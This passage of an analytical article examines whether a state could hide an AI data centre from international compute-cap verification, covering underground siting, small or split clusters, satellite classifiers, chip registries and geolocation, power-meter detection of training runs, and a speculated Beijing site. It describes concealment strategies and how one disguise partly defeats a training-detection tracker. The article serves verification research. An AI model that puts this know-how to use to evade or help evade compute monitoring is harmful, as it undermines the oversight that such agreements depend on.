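The ranges for chips reflect two estimates of power per chip. Teague and colleagues' figures imply 1.5 kW, while Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW.

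A 10 MW site would still be conspicuous to someone who knew where to look. It would need either cooling towers or an exhaust opening slightly larger than a tunnel at Pickaxe Mountain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that towers are unusual on small buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a tunnel would be even more unusual, unless a nearby factory or working mine could explain it.

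A 1 MW data centre usually has air-cooled chillers, long boxes with fans that are also used at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12 m container, and its outdoor units look like those of any air-conditioned building. Underground, a 1 MW cluster would give off less than twice the heat estimated for Fordow. Thermal images have not reliably shown whether the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon was running, even though it is on the surface, so they would probably do little better with an underground AI site of this size.

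A site that small would have no more than 1 percent of the chips in the 150 MW cluster. To match the cluster's capacity, a state would need 150 sites of 1 MW or 15 of 10 MW, and it would have to link them to train one model on all of them.

### The largest sites and newer chips

According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 was the largest cluster in the world when it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Since then the record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months. At the end of November 2026 the largest cluster was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of power for its computing equipment. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 7 percent of that capacity.

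These are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. The increase during that month is twice the power of the buried cluster. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

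Burying a site like Colossus 2 would be a project on the scale of Zheleznogorsk. At 8 m high and 2,000 square metres of floor space per 10 MW, the halls alone would require excavating about two million cubic metres of rock. Cooling towers would evaporate about 44,000 cubic metres of water a day, and air cooling would need more than 140 exhaust tunnels.

A fixed amount of computing capacity, however, needs less power each year. Google's data centre in Omaha illustrates this well because each of its buildings has the same power capacity, 79 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), the first building opened in 2024 with about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the third opened in mid-2026 with about 111,000. The fourth should hold about 304,000 in early 2028. At those ratios, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need:

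| Chips | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google, 2024 building | about 200 MW |
| Google, 2026 building | about 71 MW |
| Google, 2028 building (projected) | about 26 MW |
| Huawei, Horinger site, 2026 | about 210 MW |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. A state that had to rely on less efficient chips would therefore have to bury a site that produces much more heat for the same computing capacity.

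At 26 MW, the cluster would need about three exhaust tunnels instead of 17. Digging its halls would remove about 42,000 cubic metres of rock, less than the amount removed for a kilometre of tunnel at Pickaxe Mountain.

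## Would a hidden AI data centre be found?

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would cap the computing power a developer may use to train an AI model. A cap works only if other governments can find undeclared compute, meaning AI chips that a state keeps outside the reporting and inspection rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Six included satellite surveillance, and seven included a registry of chip locations. They found that the proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

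Governments would want to find a rival's chips even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing towards superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects they consider too dangerous. Teague and colleagues point out that this kind of deterrence depends on locating the rival's compute. Burying a cluster would weaken the threat even if the cluster were found, because it would be harder to damage.

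### How small a cluster would matter

The draft agreements measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and their upper limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If a cluster sustains a third of that speed, which is a rough allowance for the time its chips spend waiting for data, it reaches the limit after

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second).

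| Hidden cluster | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 4 hours | 2 days | 6 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 2.5 weeks | 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.5 weeks | 6 months | 48 years |
| 100 H100s | 6 months | 5 years | 480 years |

Inspectors could ignore a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips under the loosest limit, but the same cluster would break the agreement in less than three weeks under the strictest, which is in Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft. That draft would also require monitoring of groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the number in two servers.

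Governments would probably have to lower the limits over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A hidden cluster that seemed harmless when governments signed an agreement could therefore become dangerous even if no chips were added.

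### How analysts find ordinary data centres

Analysts usually read about a data centre before they see it in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers start with news reports, company announcements, social media and older databases. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large patch of cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

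Three features outside the building distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a substation. The study from the Federation of American Scientists relies on much the same features. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment:

power of the computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

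To estimate the capacity of a cooling unit, the researchers count its fans, measure their diameter and compare the result with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The method also uses an overhead to account for heat from lights and power supplies. For seven cooling towers at Google's Omaha site, each with two fans 5.5 m across, they estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW.

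The model also did well in other checks, with estimates between 77 and 118 percent of the independent figures Epoch AI had for comparison. But the researchers had adjusted the model using those same figures, so this was a lenient test. Judging by product specifications, a single estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They also found that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. For now, the method can miss a large site even if its owner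 has made no effort to hide it.

Even an accurate power figure does not establish how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts a data centre in northern China at 169 MW and about 32,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. That estimate assumes the site uses H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If the site used H100s instead, the same power would support about 113,000 of them, at 150 MW per 100,000 chips. The roof and cooling equipment could look the same in both cases.

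On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from earlier data and counting chips instead of capacity, put the share at 15 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, so many of the missing sites are ones that nobody has catalogued yet. But it concedes that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes this passage. American data centres normally need building and air-quality permits, which local governments often publish online, but a state that wanted to hide a site would not publish its permits.

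Looking for an undeclared site in China would mean searching among many legitimate ones. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, across every region of the country.

### The ten-megawatt line

Koopmanschap and Barten take their main detection figure from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. In its test set, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW and included a small university cluster. This is consistent with large cooling towers making economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW.

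This is weak evidence for a general rule. Four small sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger ones the classifier was tested on. If there were 30 and it found them all, the true detection rate could still be about 90 percent. If there were ten, it could be as low as 74 percent. They also give no false-alarm rate, which determines whether a nationwide search is manageable. At a rate of 1 percent, a search of 100,000 large industrial buildings would flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

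Nobody had tried to hide the sites in the test, and none was reported to be underground, so the result is better evidence about surface buildings than about buried ones. A classifier trained on overhead images of data centres cannot recognise a hall inside a mountain, although an analyst might recognise cooling towers beside a tunnel entrance.

A 10 MW site can also hold more computing capacity each year. At the efficiency of Google's Omaha buildings, 10 MW would have supported about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and should support 38,000 in 2028. If the smallest site that analysts can reliably detect stays at 10 MW, the amount of computing that a state with the best chips can hide will grow almost eightfold in four years.

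### What the researchers conclude

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can still find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners are not hiding them. If a state is hiding its sites, they cannot rule out undiscovered ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal. They say active concealment is under-investigated and intelligence agencies may be able to do more than published research suggests.

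Teague and colleagues ranked an ordinary-looking industrial building as the easiest option for a state hiding a cluster, followed by an underground site, with the seabed much harder than either. They added that a finished site on land might be easier to detect than one on the seabed. Their calculations cover only the seabed, so the order of the other two is a judgement. That judgement is well supported for a 150 MW cluster, because burying one would mean excavating a lot of rock and moving a lot of cooling air through tunnels, while a surface building needs no tunnels. The difference would be smaller for a 1 MW cluster, especially if a suitable tunnel already existed.

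Infrared images are more useful for checking whether a suspected data centre is running than for searching a country for hidden ones. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues hoped that infrared satellite images could help find unauthorised data centres. Thermal cameras have since shown which parts of a known American data centre were active. But they have performed poorly at North Korea's enrichment plants, and they might detect little heat from an AI cluster that released it into a river or the sea.

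### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would focus on the chips. Their first reason is that developers are learning to train one model across several data centres far apart. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each would together match a cluster of 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could probably hide one site of that size.

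They do not consider what happens if searchers find only one of the 20 sites. Splitting a cluster makes each site less conspicuous but gives searchers more sites to find. If each site had an independent 10 percent chance of being found in a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. At 2 percent per site, it would be 33 percent. Finding one site would expose only a twentieth of the chips, though it would probably start a search for the rest.

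Their second reason is that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. They cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to other work when they wrote. Inspecting every large data centre would waste effort and take foreign inspectors into buildings that run secret government networks.

The third reason is that few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant fabrication plants. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a registered site, where they would use cameras to confirm that it stayed.

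A chip could also report its own location. Trusted servers around the world would send it a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds must be within

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

of the server. Several servers together could narrow that to a region, though not to a building or a depth. The method depends on a secret key stored inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply. A chip with no outside connection could not reply at all, but its silence would tell inspectors to go and look for it.

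Chip accounting would start with the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's estimates to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

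The bound has two weaknesses. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, and a company under government pressure could report that chips were still at a site after they had been moved. The accounts would also have to be extremely accurate, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be about 0.5 percent of 20.2 million. Ordinary errors in sales records, or careless records of broken chips, could conceal it. Registering chips at the factory would avoid some of these errors, but only for new chips.

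If factory monitoring worked, no new chips could reach a hidden site after an agreement began, and analysts would have to find only those hidden beforehand. The hidden stock would shrink as servers failed. If 4 percent failed each year, roughly the highest rate that Microsoft's seabed test implies for a data centre on land, about four-fifths would still work after five years. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, each surviving chip would by then do the work of 243 of the original ones. The hidden stock would become less important only if the agreement also slowed algorithmic research.

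Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and the construction of data centres. A chip registry would be most useful for chips that a state had once declared, and satellites for sites large enough to need their own cooling towers.

### Electricity records and power meters

A 150 MW cluster running all year uses about 1.3 TWh, or roughly 0.013 percent of China's annual electricity consumption, which would be too small to notice in the national total. Records for individual customers are more useful, because data centres draw power steadily day and night while most offices and shops do not. But smelters, chemical plants and paper mills also run continuously, and cryptocurrency mines are an even closer match. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW on average.

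There are far more candidates among smaller sites. Estimates from 2023 put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and at 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Getting electricity records also requires the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power does not appear in them. Still, electricity records and satellite images fail for different reasons, so using both leaves fewer suspects than using either alone.

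A power meter can reveal more if it takes readings quickly enough. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, repeating the cycle about once a second. Power use rises while they compute and falls while they communicate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter on a site's power supply can pick out that rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

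In five-minute recordings, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings from sites that were mainly running finished models for users. At that rate, an innocent site would still trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a day's results into one decision, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run.

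They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only one defeated the tracker in most recordings, up to 73 percent in its most effective version. The combined test still caught 87 percent of training runs disguised this way within a day. The disguise also required 93 percent more computing for the same result, so an operator with 100,000 chips would in effect have about 52,000.

These results come from simulated power readings, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the tracker on a real facility. They measured the loss of efficiency on a small model and one chip. The tracker responds to any regular cycle of about the right length, and some ordinary work, such as processing large batches of documents, may have one. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand to protect the electricity grid could also hide the rhythm.

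The method also requires access to the site, because inspectors must own the meter, attach it to the facility's power supply and protect it from tampering. They can therefore use it to show that a declared site is breaking the rules, but not to find a site they don't know about. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Many utility meters instead record 15-minute averages, which cover about 900 cycles and would reduce the rhythm to less than a two-thousandth of its original size.

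### Informants and inspections

A site of any size has people who know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well because these methods can test almost any claim. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. Suppose a buried cluster has 200 staff and each has a one in 1,000 chance of informing a foreign government in any year. The chance that at least one does so would be about 18 percent in the first year and 63 percent over five years. With ten staff, the five-year chance would be about 5 percent.

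Those probabilities are invented, and the real ones would depend on pay, fear and how easily staff could leave the country. Most construction workers would know where the tunnel was but not what it was for. At Fordow and Al Kibar, human sources and leaked photographs established the site's purpose after satellite imagery had not, so a few well-placed people may be more useful sources than thousands of labourers.

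Inspectors could check a tip by visiting the site. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites a state has not declared. The notice has to be short because servers are much easier to remove than the concrete around a reactor. Negotiating access to Kumchang-ri took almost six months, which would be far too slow. Even if the servers were gone, an empty hall with enough cooling and power for 150 MW would be difficult to explain.

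If a state refused to admit inspectors, that would be weak evidence that a particular base contained AI chips, because governments have other reasons to keep foreigners out of military sites. Teague and colleagues argue, in the case of seabed monitoring, that rejecting an inspection clause would itself arouse suspicion, which is a fair point about clauses that most other states accept.

### Beijing's military complex

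The most prominent site under this kind of suspicion is a construction project about 30 km south-west of Beijing. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies were studying images of it and believed it would become a wartime command centre for China's leaders. Asia Times puts its area at 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres). According to Construction Briefing (2025), a former American intelligence official expected the site to have partly buried bunkers that would replace the Western Hills (Xishan) command centre.

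News reports described the complex as ten times the size of the Pentagon. The Pentagon has about 150 acres of floor space, so the reports seem to have compared the whole Chinese construction site with the Pentagon's floor space.

The evidence of underground work comes from satellite images of large holes. The Tribune reported that Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, saw signs of "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways", but said that a fuller assessment needed more information. It also reported that observers had seen no military presence, though signs forbade drones and photography. Dennis Wilder, who once led the CIA's analysis of China, qualified his comment on the bunker with "If confirmed", according to Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center*.

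On 31 January 2025 the imagery analyst Brady Africk posted a time-lapse of satellite images, which Newsweek Japan reproduced. The images confirmed large-scale construction but could not show what was going into the excavations. Independent analysts do not appear to have published a detailed follow-up in 2026.

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that the complex could conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The essay argues that a military headquarters would justify heavy security and give China a plausible explanation, and that the site has ample room. It compares the site's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, but the 92 acres matches the four million square feet of floor space that Meta announced. The campus's land covers about 2,250 acres,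 which is more than the Beijing site.

The larger problem is that the argument would apply equally well to any big secret base. A command centre would also have guards, buried rooms and plenty of land, and China had an obvious reason to replace its old one. These features therefore do not make a data centre more likely than it was before anyone looked at the images.

The site's electricity supply and cooling would be better evidence. A headquarters for 10,000 people might draw about 10 MW, at a generous 1 kW each. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW and need a much larger substation, plus rows of cooling towers or a large water supply. Analysts could look for these as the complex nears completion. A cluster of 1,000 chips would add only about 1.5 MW, which is well within the uncertainty about a headquarters' power use.

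China would be unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to its leaders' wartime bunker, even if the bunker held no AI chips. Without going inside, inspectors could use chip records to limit their estimate of how many chips could be there. If they could account for nearly all the chips China had bought or made, few could be in the bunker.
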